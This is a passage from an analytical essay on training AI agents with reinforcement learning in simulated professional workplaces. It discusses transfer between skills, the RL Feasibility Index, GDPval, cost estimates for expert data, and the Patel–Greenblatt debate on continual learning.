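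The finance result is weaker evidence than it looks. The model also lost 3.84 points on finance itself, so it had no improvement to carry over. Before training, it scored only 3.3% on the medical questions, which are answered yes, no or maybe. Guessing would score higher, so the model was probably failing to answer in the required form.

In a controlled experiment, Hu and colleagues also trained three copies of a model with 1.5 billion weights, each on 40,000 problems from one area. Training on mathematics helped with code, but training on either one made the model worse at questions about law, finance and medicine. The copy trained on knowledge questions got worse at those questions too. This is good evidence that training on mathematics doesn't make a small model better at legal questions, but weaker evidence about agents that look up what they need in a client's files.

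### Reinforcement learning and imitation

A developer could also have its experts provide demonstrations, so it matters whether skills learned by imitation carry over as well as those learned by reinforcement learning. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025), the best-known study of this question, trained models on an arithmetic card game and a navigation task, then changed the rules or the appearance. Models trained by reinforcement learning coped with the changes, while those trained by supervised fine-tuning (SFT) struggled. Fine-tuning the models first was still useful because it made the format of their answers stable enough for reinforcement learning to work.

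One likely reason is that reinforcement learning trains on the model's own attempts, so it changes the model less than imitation does. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) cites evidence that imitation can overwrite existing skills, whereas GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, tends to strengthen them.

Later studies have narrowed the claim. In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025), ordinary fine-tuning matched or beat reinforcement learning when the training data was suitable. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) points out that some earlier comparisons trained models only briefly or on solutions without long written reasoning. Many also measured whether a model kept its old abilities, which is different from measuring whether it gained new ones.

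Liu and colleagues' experiments suggest that the choice of demonstrations strongly affects which skills a model keeps during later training. When their model first imitated examples from WebShop and two other environments, later training on Sokoban reduced its WebShop score by 11%, compared with 56% without that preparation. But the examples didn't include Sokoban, and the prepared model lost 36% of its Sokoban score when it later trained on WebShop, while the unprepared model lost none. A developer that buys demonstrations only for banking may therefore make the model's other skills easier to lose.

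### Professional knowledge or better work habits

Surge and Mercor conclude that expert data teaches models to work more like professionals. Both sell that data and chose which benchmarks to report. The gains they report are too consistent to dismiss, but their cause is much less certain.

Mehta and colleagues credit the transfer to Corecraft's realism, varied tasks and expert-written rubrics, but no run in the study isolates the effect of any of these. They leave comparisons with synthetic tasks, simpler rubrics or a less complex shop to future work. Liu and colleagues' results give some reason to doubt the importance of realism, since training on Sokoban preserved other skills better than training in a fairly realistic simulated household. But they studied just four environments and call their evidence only indicative.

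Mercor argues that data matters more than the choice of algorithm, because its best change to the algorithm added 3.9 points while training as a whole added 10 to 12. But the gain of 10 to 12 points compares training with no training. It doesn't show that expert tasks work better than cheaper ones, because Mercor didn't train a model on cheaper tasks.

The models also still had many basic skills to learn. A model that can't find the right file will improve sharply once it learns to search, whatever the file contains. Leading models have mostly learned these skills. By late 2026, Mercor's leaderboard showed Gemini 4 Argon at 82.4% on the revised APEX-Agents. Training on the same tasks might help a model that good much less.

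Some of the gain may even come from hedging, or listing every possibility. The training runs used the original benchmark, which rewarded hedging, rather than the version Mercor (2026) released in September, which doesn't. Foody and colleagues argued in February that AC-Small's answers were too short to suggest hedging, but testing AC-Small on the new version would be more convincing.

One of Mercor's examples shows how hard it is to tell whether a trained model knows more or just works more carefully. The task, written for a lawyer, was to decide whether a company's payments to shareholders complied with US tax law. The original GLM 4.6 read the payment records, assumed that they matched each shareholder's stake, and approved them. The trained model read the tax code over nine steps, ran scripts to check the payments, as a careful lawyer would, and found that one shareholder had received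 too much in two of the years. But the tax code was among the files, so the model may have learned to look up the rule and check the sums without learning any more law.

A controlled experiment could separate these explanations. A developer would train copies of one model in the same harness, with the same amount of computation, on four sets of tasks:

| Training tasks | What it would mean if this set worked as well as the first |
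|---|---|
| Expert banking tasks with expert rubrics | – |
| Clerical tasks in the same simulated banks, such as finding and copying a figure | The gain comes from using files and tools |
| The same banking tasks with rubrics written by a model | Expert rubrics add little |
| Expert tasks from a distant profession, such as nursing | The gain doesn't depend on knowledge of banking |

Each copy would then take tests in banking, law and medicine, with a limit on the length of answers. Half of the tests would supply the right files, and the other half would require the copy to find them. If training had taught professional knowledge, the copy trained on expert banking tasks should score highest in banking even when every copy has the right files. If training had taught only search and tool use, that advantage should disappear when the files are supplied. Repeating the experiment with a leading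 model would show whether the training still helps a model that already has the basic skills.

The tests would have to be large, because the four copies would probably differ less from each other than from an untrained model. At a pass rate of 25%, with one attempt per task, each profession's test would need about 600 tasks for a five-point difference to be twice its standard error, compared with the 150 tasks in Corecraft's test.

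## Which occupations can be covered, and with how many experts

If skills a model learns in a simulated bank carry over only partly to hospital work, a developer that wants the model to do that work also has to build a simulated hospital. It can do this only for work that software can imitate and a grader can score, and the cost depends on how many experts each new kind of work requires.

### Scoring the work of 894 occupations

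The US Department of Labor's O\*NET database describes each occupation with about 20 short statements of what people in it do, such as "prepare reports". These job tasks are distinct from the training tasks that developers build. In *What Jobs Can AI Learn?*, Tomei and Klein Teeselink had a language model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, judge how feasible it would be to build a training environment for each of the 17,951 job tasks. They call the result the RL (reinforcement learning) Feasibility Index.

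The model first decided whether a job task requires a physical body. It put 43.9% of the tasks it scored in this group, and they received zero. It then rated the other 10,045 from 1 to 10 on eight dimensions:

| Dimension | What earns a high score | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | A program can check the result | 5.2 |
| Simulability | A computer can cheaply copy the setting | 5.6 |
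| Observability | The necessary information exists in digital form | 5.8 |
| Variability | One instance of the task is much like another | 4.4 |
| Decision depth | Few decisions depend on earlier ones | 5.4 |
| Feedback | Signals of success are frequent and specific | 5.9 |
| Tool access | An agent can work through commands, without a graphical interface | 6.6 |
| Tangible output | The work produces something a grader can inspect | 6.6 |

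If $\bar S$ is the average of a job task's eight scores, its index is

$$\frac{\bar S-1}{9}\times 100.$$

The average non-physical job task scores 52. An occupation's index is the average score of all its job tasks, weighted by importance, with physical tasks scored as zero.

Data entry keyers have the highest index, at 76.1, followed by proofreaders at 75.5 and payroll clerks at 75.2. Tax preparers score 70.9. Forty-seven occupations score zero, including dishwashers and stonemasons. Among broad groups, computing occupations average 56.1 and business and financial ones 50.4, which puts the two fields where developers have done the most near the top. Mid-level jobs score higher on average than entry-level or executive ones.

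Older measures of exposure to AI are mostly based on what models can already do. The best-known, from 2024, is based on whether a language model could at least halve the time a job task takes. Chief executives and musicians rank high on that measure but low on the new index, because models can help with their documents but nobody can easily simulate or grade the rest of their work. Power plant operators and railroad conductors rank low on the 2024 measure but high on the new index. They write little, but their instruments give immediate feedback and a simulator can reproduce their controls.

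The new index and the main version of the 2024 measure have a correlation of 0.91 across all occupations, but 0.38 when Tomei and Klein Teeselink leave out physical job tasks. Most of the agreement therefore comes from both measures giving low scores to the same physical work, and the older measure does little to confirm the new scores for office work.

### Weaknesses of the index

Each dimension has the same weight, so changing one of them can move a score by at most 12.5 points. Tomei and Klein Teeselink call simulability a prerequisite, without which training is impractical, but a job task with 1 for simulability and 9 for everything else would still score 78, higher than the average for data entry. They defend equal weights by arguing that a task that can be verified but not simulated is no more trainable than one that can be simulated but not verified. This is a good reason to treat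 the two alike, but it is also a reason to multiply them, so that a very low score on either pulls the whole index down.

Few job tasks are likely to be this lopsided, because most of the dimensions are positively correlated. The main exception is tool access, which is almost uncorrelated with verification. The index may therefore be too high for work that people do in convenient software but that has no agreed standard of quality.

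The median score is low because so many occupations are largely physical, so scoring above it doesn't mean that training would be easy. Marriage and family therapists score slightly above the median, although the paper uses psychotherapy as an example of work whose results are hard to verify.

Two other models, GPT-5.6 Luna and GLM-5.3, repeated the scoring, and the three models' occupation scores correlated at about 0.97. But all three followed the same instructions and might make the same mistakes about what a job involves. They also had to count methods that could plausibly exist within five years, so a high score is partly a forecast. Tomei and Klein Teeselink have not tested the index against actual automation. A more direct test would be to train a model on equal numbers of tasks from high-scoring and low-scoring work and see which set improves it more.

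### How GDPval chose 44 occupations

A developer with a limited budget might prioritize the work that pays the most over the work that is easiest to simulate. To choose occupations for GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional work, Patwardhan and colleagues started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. Within each sector, they picked the occupations with the highest total pay among those whose tasks are at least 60% digital. Workers in the resulting 44 occupations together earn about $3 trillion a year.

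Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work and produced the finished files. In one task, an audio technician for a touring band has to draw a one-page plan of the stage showing every microphone, amplifier and monitor, with numbered lists of inputs and outputs. Each task went through an average of five human reviews. To score a model, another expert in the same occupation compares its work with the professional's without being told which is which. The comparison isn't always fully blind, because Grok's answers occasionally mentioned Grok by name.

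In the original 2025 results, Claude Opus 4.1 did best, matching or beating the professional's work in 47.6% of comparisons on the 220 public tasks. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reports 84.9% for GPT-5.5 and 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7. By July 2026, the results table in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) had replaced the win rate against professionals with ratings from a version of the test, run by the evaluation firm Artificial Analysis, in which models judge the work.

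These are Elo ratings, a system that originated in chess. If one competitor's rating is $d$ points higher than another's, its expected share of wins is

$$\frac{1}{1+10^{-d/400}}.$$

At that time, the scale put professionals' work at about 1,000, according to systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2*. OpenAI's table rates GPT-5.5 at 1,494, which implies that it would win about 94% of comparisons with professionals. When humans graded the comparisons, it had won or tied 84.9%. Model judges may therefore rate AI work more favorably than professionals do, although the two tests also gave the model different tools and the ratings depend heavily on comparisons between models.

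In late November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* ranked Claude Opus 5.5 first with 1866, ahead of Meta's Muse Wonder Full with 1857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro with 1856. The margin of error is about 26 points, so the order of these three could be due to chance. The current scale is anchored to another AI model, so it doesn't show how far these models are from human professionals. Newer models don't always score higher. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra scored about 45 points lower than GPT-5.6 Sol, after taking 24 turns per task instead of 45.

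GDPval leaves much of these 44 jobs untested. It excludes physical work, work that depends heavily on unwritten knowledge, and anything that requires talking to other people, using a company's proprietary software or handling personal data. Each prompt supplies the full context and asks for one finished product, whereas a professional often has to find out what the client wants first. Models did worse when Patwardhan and colleagues gave them less context.

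### What it would cost to cover all non-physical work

A test can represent an occupation with 30 tasks, but training requires far more. Suppose a developer wanted to cover all of the roughly 10,000 non-physical job tasks in the index, with 1,000 training tasks for each at $2,000 apiece. The cost would be

$$10{,}000\times1{,}000\times\$2{,}000=\$20\text{ billion}.$$

This is about half of Anthropic's annual compute bill at its late-2026 rate. If each training task took an expert ten hours, the whole set would take 100 million hours, or 50,000 years of full-time work. Mercor's experts worked 2.5 million hours in the second quarter of 2026, and at that pace they would need ten years to complete the set.

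The least certain assumption is the 1,000 training tasks. It implies about 20,000 for a fully digital occupation, which is close to the 24,667 that DeepSeek used for coding. Mercor's September run had only 1,928 for three professions, or about 32 per job task, and the resulting model still failed most of the test. So 1,000 is a reasonable guess, but the right number could be very different. The table changes one assumption at a time:

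| Assumption | Total cost |
|---|---|
| Starting estimate | $20 billion |
| Only the 4,500 job tasks with the highest index | $9 billion |
| 100 training tasks per job task | $2 billion |
| 5,000 training tasks per job task | $100 billion |
| $200 per training task | $2 billion |
| $10,000 per training task | $100 billion |

The estimated cost ranges from $90 million if all the cheapest assumptions hold to $500 billion if all the most expensive ones do. Leaving out the less feasible half of the work saves much less than finding a way to train on fewer or cheaper tasks.

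Transfer could provide the first of these savings. Suppose the developer trained a model fully on 500 varied job tasks, and the skills it learned meant that the other 9,500 needed only 100 training tasks each. The total would fall to 1.45 million training tasks, which would cost $2.9 billion. If the other 9,500 still needed 500 training tasks each, the cost would be $10.5 billion. The experiments so far make large savings plausible for finding files and using tools, but there is less evidence of savings on professional knowledge.

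A developer also doesn't have to cover every occupation. At the starting assumptions, covering a fully digital occupation with 20 job tasks costs $40 million. Covering the 44 occupations in GDPval would cost at most about $1.8 billion, or 0.06% of the $3 trillion their workers earn each year. But the cost of building an environment is fixed, as Tomei and Klein Teeselink point out, so it is worth paying only for work that enough people do. A cost of $40 million is $80 per worker in an occupation with 500,000 workers, but $80,000 per worker in one with 500, where the developer might also struggle to find enough experts willing to help.

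These estimates leave out compute and the software the agents work in. They also assume the developer pays only once, although training tasks become too easy as models improve.

### Workplaces that models build

Developers can reduce the cost per task by having models do the experts' work. Coding pipelines already produce tasks this way, and *MiMo-V2.6* (Xiaomi, October 2026) describes a similar method for office work.

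Xiaomi starts by collecting real files, which it uses directly or as patterns for new ones. Agents write local imitations of workplace software, including its error messages, so that thousands of attempts can run without an outside service. A planning agent designs a workplace, using web searches to keep the details realistic. Other agents then write the files and fill the databases in parallel. A review agent checks that names, dates and totals agree, and inconsistencies are repaired in repeated rounds before the workplace is ready.

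To create the tasks, Xiaomi surveys common professional work and condenses it into a set of basic assignments. An agent explores each workplace, adapts the assignments to what it finds there, and writes a rubric of yes-or-no items. Code checks some items, such as a database value, and a model judges the others. As with Xiaomi's coding tasks, a review agent then uses sample attempts to correct items that are too strict or too lax. For these tasks, the attempts come from models of different abilities. Xiaomi also tests the rubrics on fake solutions that look correct, and adds checks that the agent attempting the task hasn't altered unrelated files.

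The pipeline has produced thousands of environments. MiMo-V2.6-Pro, the model trained on them, scored 53.1 on AutomationBench, a test of work across several business applications, compared with 16.0 for its predecessor and 50.3 for Claude Opus 5. On GDPval-AA v2.1, it scored 1673, compared with 1107 for its predecessor and 1708 for Claude Opus 5.

These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the generated workplaces. General tool use made up only 12% of the reinforcement learning tasks, while coding made up 68%, and Xiaomi added another stage of training afterwards. The AutomationBench score rose during the reinforcement learning run, so that run contributed to the improvement, but some of the gain may have come from the coding tasks.

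People still supply some of the material, including the real files and some of the coding tasks. For work that is especially hard to verify, such as scientific research, Xiaomi skips this pipeline and fine-tunes separate models on generated demonstrations, then uses those models to train the main one.

*Apodex 1.1* (2026) describes a pipeline from another AI developer, Apodex. The pipeline's registry lists 33 fields, 318 occupations and 1,208 groups of finished products, such as types of report. It has seven times as many occupations as GDPval, but only about four product groups for each.

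Apodex first sets the facts of a fictional business and then creates the files an agent will see. For the simulated manufacturer, it might set the company's debt at $180 million, put that figure in a letter from the lender, and leave an outdated figure of $300 million in several spreadsheets. Code can calculate the correct share price from the original facts, while the agent has to work out which file to trust. Apodex accepts a figure as an answer only if code can derive it again from an authoritative source or trace it to an actual document.

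After each round of training, Apodex analyses the model's failures and builds new tasks around its weaknesses. Experts and users help decide which weaknesses matter. In Apodex's own comparison, the finished system did better than the others on a finance benchmark, but it ran as a team of agents, so the result can't be credited to its training environments alone.

### Recording people at work

Companies can also collect training data from employees doing their normal jobs. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* cites an April 2026 Reuters report that Meta had begun capturing its employees' mouse movements, keystrokes and screenshots to train agents. It also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI expects AI systems to train on recordings of professionals doing their daily work.

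Recordings could supply much of what finished documents leave out, such as the growth rates a banker tried and rejected. Recording also takes almost none of the banker's time, so a company could collect thousands of hours of recordings for less than it would pay experts to act out the same work.

However, a recording is only a demonstration. It shows that the banker changed 3% to 2% but not necessarily why, and it includes bad habits along with good ones. To use it for reinforcement learning, a developer would still have to build an environment and a grader. A manager's later corrections might help with scoring, much as users' reactions do for Cursor.

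Each company can also record only the jobs it has. Meta can record its programmers and lawyers, but to cover tax preparation or air traffic control, a developer would have to persuade other employers to let it record their staff. Those employers have the same reasons to refuse as the businesses that won't share their files, and the recordings would capture their clients' confidential information.

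### Measuring what a model can't yet do

Mercor's Brendan Foody argues that a model can't reliably list its own mistakes. If he is right, a person has to measure the abilities that the model doesn't yet have.

Apodex's method shows that this isn't true of all work. Creating a problem can be much easier than solving it. A model that knows the manufacturer's debt can hide the figure among hundreds of files and then fail to find it when it attempts the task without that knowledge. The answer key is still right, so the task measures an ability the model lacks.

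This works only when the answer follows from facts that the generator chose. It can't show whether a real lender's letter would look like the generated one, or whether an experienced banker would have questioned the deal itself. If the generator misunderstands how lenders rank in a bankruptcy, it may build the mistake into both the files and the answer. *Apodex 1.1* warns that a task, its tests and its reference solution can all share the same error, so it requires independent checks. But similar models may share a misconception, which a practising banker would be more likely to notice.

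Experts could therefore do far less of the work on tasks with definite answers. If they checked 50 generated tasks for each of the 10,000 non-physical job tasks, and each check took an hour, they would need 500,000 hours, or 250 years of full-time work instead of 50,000. At $150 an hour, this would cost $75 million. They would have to do more if the samples contained many errors.

Work that depends on judgement would need many more experts. At least a quarter of the non-physical job tasks in the RL Feasibility Index scored 3 or less for verification. If experts had to write all the training tasks for 2,500 of these job tasks, at ten hours and $2,000 per training task, it would take 12,500 years of full-time work and cost $5 billion. Experts are also most likely to disagree on these job tasks, as the three psychiatrists did about suicide and self-harm, so paying for more of their time wouldn't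 necessarily give a model a clearer standard to learn from.

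## The argument that training skill by skill cannot reach most work

A model trained on every job task that O\*NET lists for an occupation would still not know how one particular employer does things. The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, argued that this gap makes it impossible to automate jobs by preparing models for one skill after another. (He is not the Patel who wrote with Kourabi about environments.) His argument has five steps:

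1. A system that learned on the job as people do would not need training in each skill beforehand. People don't rehearse every program they might ever use.
2. Developers pay a whole supply chain to build skills in beforehand, such as using a web browser or making financial models in Excel.
3. So developers don't expect models to learn on the job soon.
4. Most jobs need judgement and knowledge that differ between employers and from one day to the next, and no environment built in advance contains them.
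5. So training in a fixed set of skills can't automate even one whole job.

Patel's example comes from a dinner with a biologist and an AI researcher. Part of the biologist's work was to look at slides and decide whether a dot was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. The researcher called this a textbook problem for deep learning and said it would be easy to train for. Patel objects that it isn't worth building a training pipeline for the way one laboratory prepares its slides, then another for the next small task there.

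That depends on how much time the task takes. Suppose a classifier takes 40 hours of skilled work to build. A laboratory that spends ten hours a week on these slides recovers the time in four weeks. One that spends ten minutes a week needs 240 weeks, and may well change its staining method before then. Coding agents can now write much of such a pipeline, which reduces the hours needed, but the biologist still has to label the examples, whereas a new lab assistant might need only a few corrections.

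### How much progress is purchased expertise

Patel drew support from *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) by Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of Zyphra, which develops open models. Millidge thinks data matched to the tasks developers want models to do accounts for much of the progress that extra computing power can't explain, which forecasters often credit to better algorithms. He includes in this data billions of dollars' worth of questions, worked answers and environments from doctors, PhDs and other experts. He points out that Qwen3 has almost the same architecture and training setup as the much older Llama 2 but performs far better.

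Millidge compares training models skill by skill to the era of expert systems, when programmers wrote specialists' reasoning into software as rules. If models need so much of this help, he reasons, they must still lack the central ability to learn, and covering every human skill this way would be slow and extremely expensive. He says he has no detailed evidence, and proposes training old and new model designs on old and new data to see whether design or data makes the difference.

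Patel and Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, later ran a small version of this test and published it on the Dwarkesh Podcast site. They combined model designs and public pretraining datasets from 2019 to 2025. Better data reduced the computation needed to reach a given score by a factor of 12.0, and better designs reduced it by a factor of 3.7. This supports Millidge on the importance of data, although the models were tiny and the tests easy. More importantly, the data had improved mainly because researchers had become better at filtering web pages. The experiment included no expert-made data, so it didn't measure the value of the data that developers buy from experts.

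Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, doubts that the experts matter so much. In *Human level AIs might build runaway superintelligences by 2032*, a debate with Patel in summer 2026, he guessed that removing the last two doublings of expert data would not make a huge difference. He thinks environments have improved since 2024 mainly because developers know better what to build and use AI labour to build it.

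Patel replied that Google was reportedly paying close to $2 billion for Mechanize, the environment vendor. When Greenblatt pointed out that developers spend perhaps 10 or 20 times as much on compute as on data, Patel compared data to oil, which is a small percentage of GDP but one the economy can't do without. The comparison shows that some expert data could be essential, but not that doubling the amount would speed up progress, which was Greenblatt's point.

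### What developers' purchases reveal

Patel's argument is weakest where it infers what developers expect from what they buy. Under the previous section's starting assumptions, training tasks for a fully digital occupation cost $40 million. If the new skills brought in $10 million a month, the developer would recover that cost in four months. It would therefore still buy the tasks even if it expected models to learn on the job within a year.

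A reader replying on the Dwarkesh Podcast site made a similar point about OpenAI's hiring of former bankers. The reader thought it suggested that OpenAI wanted to sell specialised models to customers who pay well, and was little evidence of how the company hoped to reach general intelligence. Purchases from a much wider range of professions would be better evidence for Patel's argument, the reader said. OpenAI's launch of a financial product nine months later fits this explanation, though its GDPval tasks, which come from 44 occupations, show that its interest extends well beyond banking.

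Patel does reply to a related claim, that developers are training these skills in order to automate AI research. He says a model doesn't need a consultant's skill with PowerPoint to do research, so developers must want that skill for its own value. That may be true, but the money they earn from the skill can pay for the research.

A model that could learn on the job might still benefit from advance training. A developer can teach a skill once and copy it to every user, which is more efficient than having each copy learn it again at each company. People have the same reason to go to university before they start work, although they can learn on the job. Patel accepts this for common tools such as browsers and terminals. But he thinks people underestimate how much of most jobs is specific to a company, and a developer can't teach knowledge that it doesn't have.

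### Whether a model can pick up local knowledge from files

Much of what a new employee learns is written down somewhere. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, responded to an earlier version of Patel's argument. He called continual learning, the ability to keep learning while in use, "a systems problem rather than a learning problem". On this view, a model needs a large context, good memory and access to a company's files, and its weights can stay fixed.

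Patel replied with an analogy in *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*. A student who has never played the saxophone tries it once, writes notes and leaves. The next beginner reads the notes, tries, and adds more. However long this goes on, no beginner will play well at the first attempt, because the experience has to change the player's brain. He argues that a model that only leaves notes for its next session has the same problem.

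The analogy fits some kinds of work better than others. A bank can record its preference for medians over averages in one sentence, and an agent that finds the sentence can follow it. It is harder to describe in words how a macrophage looks under one laboratory's stain. A model could keep labelled images in its memory instead, but that won't work for everything an experienced employee has learned to notice.

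Greenblatt suggests that developers could instead train models in a huge variety of environments where they must work out an unfamiliar situation, learn quickly from feedback and recover from mistakes. The models might then learn how to learn. He imagines one learning a job at the chipmaker TSMC by doing it, even though that work would not be in its training data.

His evidence comes from code. He estimates that a 2026 model can understand a large codebase in an hour about as well as a person can in a few weeks, whereas models from 2024 and early 2025 could match perhaps a day of a person's work. The 2026 models still fall short of someone who has worked on the code for two years. These are impressions rather than measurements, and a codebase is unusually well suited to this kind of rapid learning because nearly everything the model needs is in the files.

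Patel doubts that such quickness would carry over to persuading a president or running Google. He said a brilliant graduate put in charge of negotiations with Iran wouldn't know what to do. Greenblatt answered that a fast learner with time to practise and consult people would do fairly well, since most fields are shallower than they look. Both treat this as an empirical question. Another reader of Patel's essay suggested a good test, which is to check whether models trained in more environments also pick up new tasks faster once in use, without further training. The transfer experiments measured the model's score on unfamiliar tasks rather than how fast it improves as it works on them.

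### How much one attempt can teach

If a model learns very little from each attempt in reinforcement learning, training it one skill at a time will take an enormous number of attempts. The philosopher Toby Ord made this case in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025).

Ord measures learning in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Picking one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 takes about 16 bits. A model well into pretraining can predict most of that from the context, so Ord estimates that each token teaches it about 3 bits. In reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail grader, the model writes a whole attempt before it learns anything. If it passes with probability $p$, the result carries

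$$H(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. This is 1 bit at a pass rate of 50%, the maximum, and only 0.14 bits at 2%. An attempt of 10,000 tokens therefore yields at most 0.0001 bits per token, which is 30,000 times less than pretraining. For an attempt of 1 million tokens, about what Ord thinks a task of an hour or two might take, the difference is 3 million times.

Each step of Xiaomi's training run included 25,088 attempts. With pass-or-fail grading, the model could learn at most 25,088 bits from each step, as much as it would get from about 8,400 tokens of pretraining text, roughly the length of a long magazine article.

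Ord notes that these figures are upper limits and that some bits are worth far more than others. For example, whether an attempt succeeded matters more than the exact wording of a hasty internet comment. Partial credit can also provide more information. A score based on how many of 29 equally weighted criteria an answer meets has 30 possible values, so it can carry up to $\log_2 30 = 4.9$ bits, though Ord doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits from it.

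A few bits can still improve a model a lot if it already has the skill and only has to learn when to use it. Choosing the best of 1,000 approaches it already knows takes about 10 bits, while teaching it all of a bank's procedures would take many more.

Ord guesses that reinforcement learning makes models very good at the tasks developers choose but improves little else, whereas pretraining improved thousands of skills nobody had planned for. That would support Patel's argument, but the transfer experiments only partly fit Ord's guess, because better tool use carried over to other fields.

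Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) responds to a different calculation by Ord. In OpenAI's chart for its o1 model, Ord had noticed that 100 times more computation when answering raised the score on a mathematics test from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times more reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. Since the second gain is about half the first, matching the first would take $100^2$, or 10,000, times more reinforcement learning.

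Epoch AI objects that the chart has few points and no numbers on its horizontal axis, and that the slope depends on the training method. In one study, which used much less computation than OpenAI did, a better algorithm produced more than twice the slope of GRPO. Doubling the slope would remove nearly all of the disadvantage Ord found. Epoch AI also estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. These are good reasons to distrust the 10,000 figure, but they don't change the limit on how many bits a pass-or-fail score can carry.

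### Whether better environments would cause a jump

In Redwood Research's *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025), Greenblatt argued against expecting better reinforcement learning environments to bring a sudden leap. Some people had expected one, and thought that limit would matter less as a result, because early reinforcement learning had relied on poor environments. Greenblatt wrote that better environments had probably driven much of the progress of late 2024 and 2025, so the existing trend already included their effect. He expected them to keep contributing, but as one of many advances that together keep the trend going. By his count, AI had seen only about two advances in 20 years large enough to break a trend.

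Greenblatt argued that putting more effort into environments would bring only a modest net gain, even if developers had only just begun to take them seriously, because the effort would come from other projects that were nearly as useful. He expected only gradual progress toward the more ambitious goal of models building their own environments, because models would help people build mediocre ones well before they could build good ones alone.

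Greenblatt also calculated that if a developer spent $20 billion a year and put 5% of it into environments, that $1 billion would buy 10 million environments at $100 each or 100,000 at $10,000 each. Spending on that scale would take time to organise, which was another reason to expect steady progress.

Within months he revised his forecasts, though not mainly because of environments. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), he reported that models could often complete software projects that would take a person months or even years, as long as the result was easy and cheap to check and the work needed few new ideas. He estimated that models could handle tasks about 20 times as long on such work as on METR's standard tests, when he had expected a factor of 4. He nearly doubled his probability that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of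 2028, from about 15% to just under 30%. He attributed the change to stronger models than he had expected, a coming increase in training compute, and better harnesses. Improved environments may have helped produce those stronger models, but developers don't publish enough to tell.

Greenblatt explains the software results by two advantages of tasks that are easy to check. The developer can train on them, and the model can test its own work as it goes and fix whatever fails. In finance, a rubric gives only the first advantage, because the agent building a valuation can't see the rubric. Greenblatt thinks performance drops when only the developer can check the work, and drops again, but by less, when the work is hard for anyone to check. If he is right, success in coding is a poor guide to what rubrics will achieve in banking.

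### The forecasts against 2026

In December 2025 Patel wrote that models were becoming more impressive at the rate optimists predicted, but more useful only at the rate sceptics predicted. The first claim has held up and, if anything, was too cautious. In September 2026 OpenAI's agents solved a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics in 88 hours. A forecaster who scored her January predictions on the blog Planned Obsolescence (2026) found that her forecast for software tasks already looked too conservative by early March. The many theorems AI produced later in the year also appeared to overturn her prediction that no AI would get a paper into a top mathematics journal, although that case was less clear.

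Scores on office work rose quickly too. The best result on APEX-Agents went from 24.0% in January to 82.4% by late 2026, though on a revised set of tasks. If Patel's argument predicted slow progress on banking tasks, that prediction was wrong. But the tasks leave out meetings, negotiation and much else, so even a perfect score wouldn't show that an agent could do a banker's whole job.

The evidence on judgement comes mostly from people's experience using the models. Greenblatt found that the models' "taste", the ability to make good decisions in unclear cases, was improving much more slowly than their general ability as agents and didn't carry over well between fields. In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, described a cycle in which a new model amazes people, then seems dumb after about a month as they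 run into its weaker judgement. But Greenblatt adds that even among kinds of work that are difficult to check, it is hard to name one in which current models aren't far better than GPT-4.

Patel has since changed his forecast. In December 2025 he thought it very implausible that AI without a child's ability to learn would work out how to build AI that had it. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. AI's work in mathematics persuaded him that a model can make major discoveries by persisting and connecting known ideas, and he thinks the same abilities are valuable in AI research. He also cites METR, which spent three months inside Anthropic and concluded that the company was progressing on well-defined tasks twice as fast as a year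 earlier, mostly because of its own use of AI.

He has kept much of the original argument. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he says that missing learning abilities still limit what models can do at work, and that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't be his video editor. He now expects models with narrow skills to invent the systems that will do whole jobs. He also says that, on the available evidence, improvements in data come mainly from AI researchers with no expertise in other fields, which is closer to Greenblatt's position than to Millidge's. Millidge said in September that reinforcement learning already generalises to some extent, and that a lasting gap between training environments and real work is unlikely.

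Others are less convinced. Lambert (2026), in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, predicts that models will become superhuman at engineering the systems that train AI, but that this won't make future models very different in kind. Ege Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, according to Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, which is notably late given that he co-founded Mechanize, a company that sells environments.

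Researchers have made less visible progress on learning on the job itself. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted that continual learning would be satisfactorily solved in 2026. With the year nearly over, the clearest published example of learning from deployment is still Cursor's training on users' reactions. All users share the resulting model, so it learns what programmers generally want rather than how one company works.

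Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and Khurram Javed have founded Oak Lab to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience rather than from human material. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Sutton says their methods can cure catastrophic forgetting, in which a network tends to lose old skills as it learns new ones. If that works in large models, a company could let its copy of the model learn from every correction an employee makes.

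Running such a copy might be expensive, though. Patel calculates that a model like DeepSeek-V3 uses its hardware efficiently only when it handles more than 2,400 requests at once. If each customer needs its own full set of weights, a large bank could generate that many requests, but a single user might need over 100 times as much computation per request. The biologist's laboratory would generate a number of requests much closer to a single user's.
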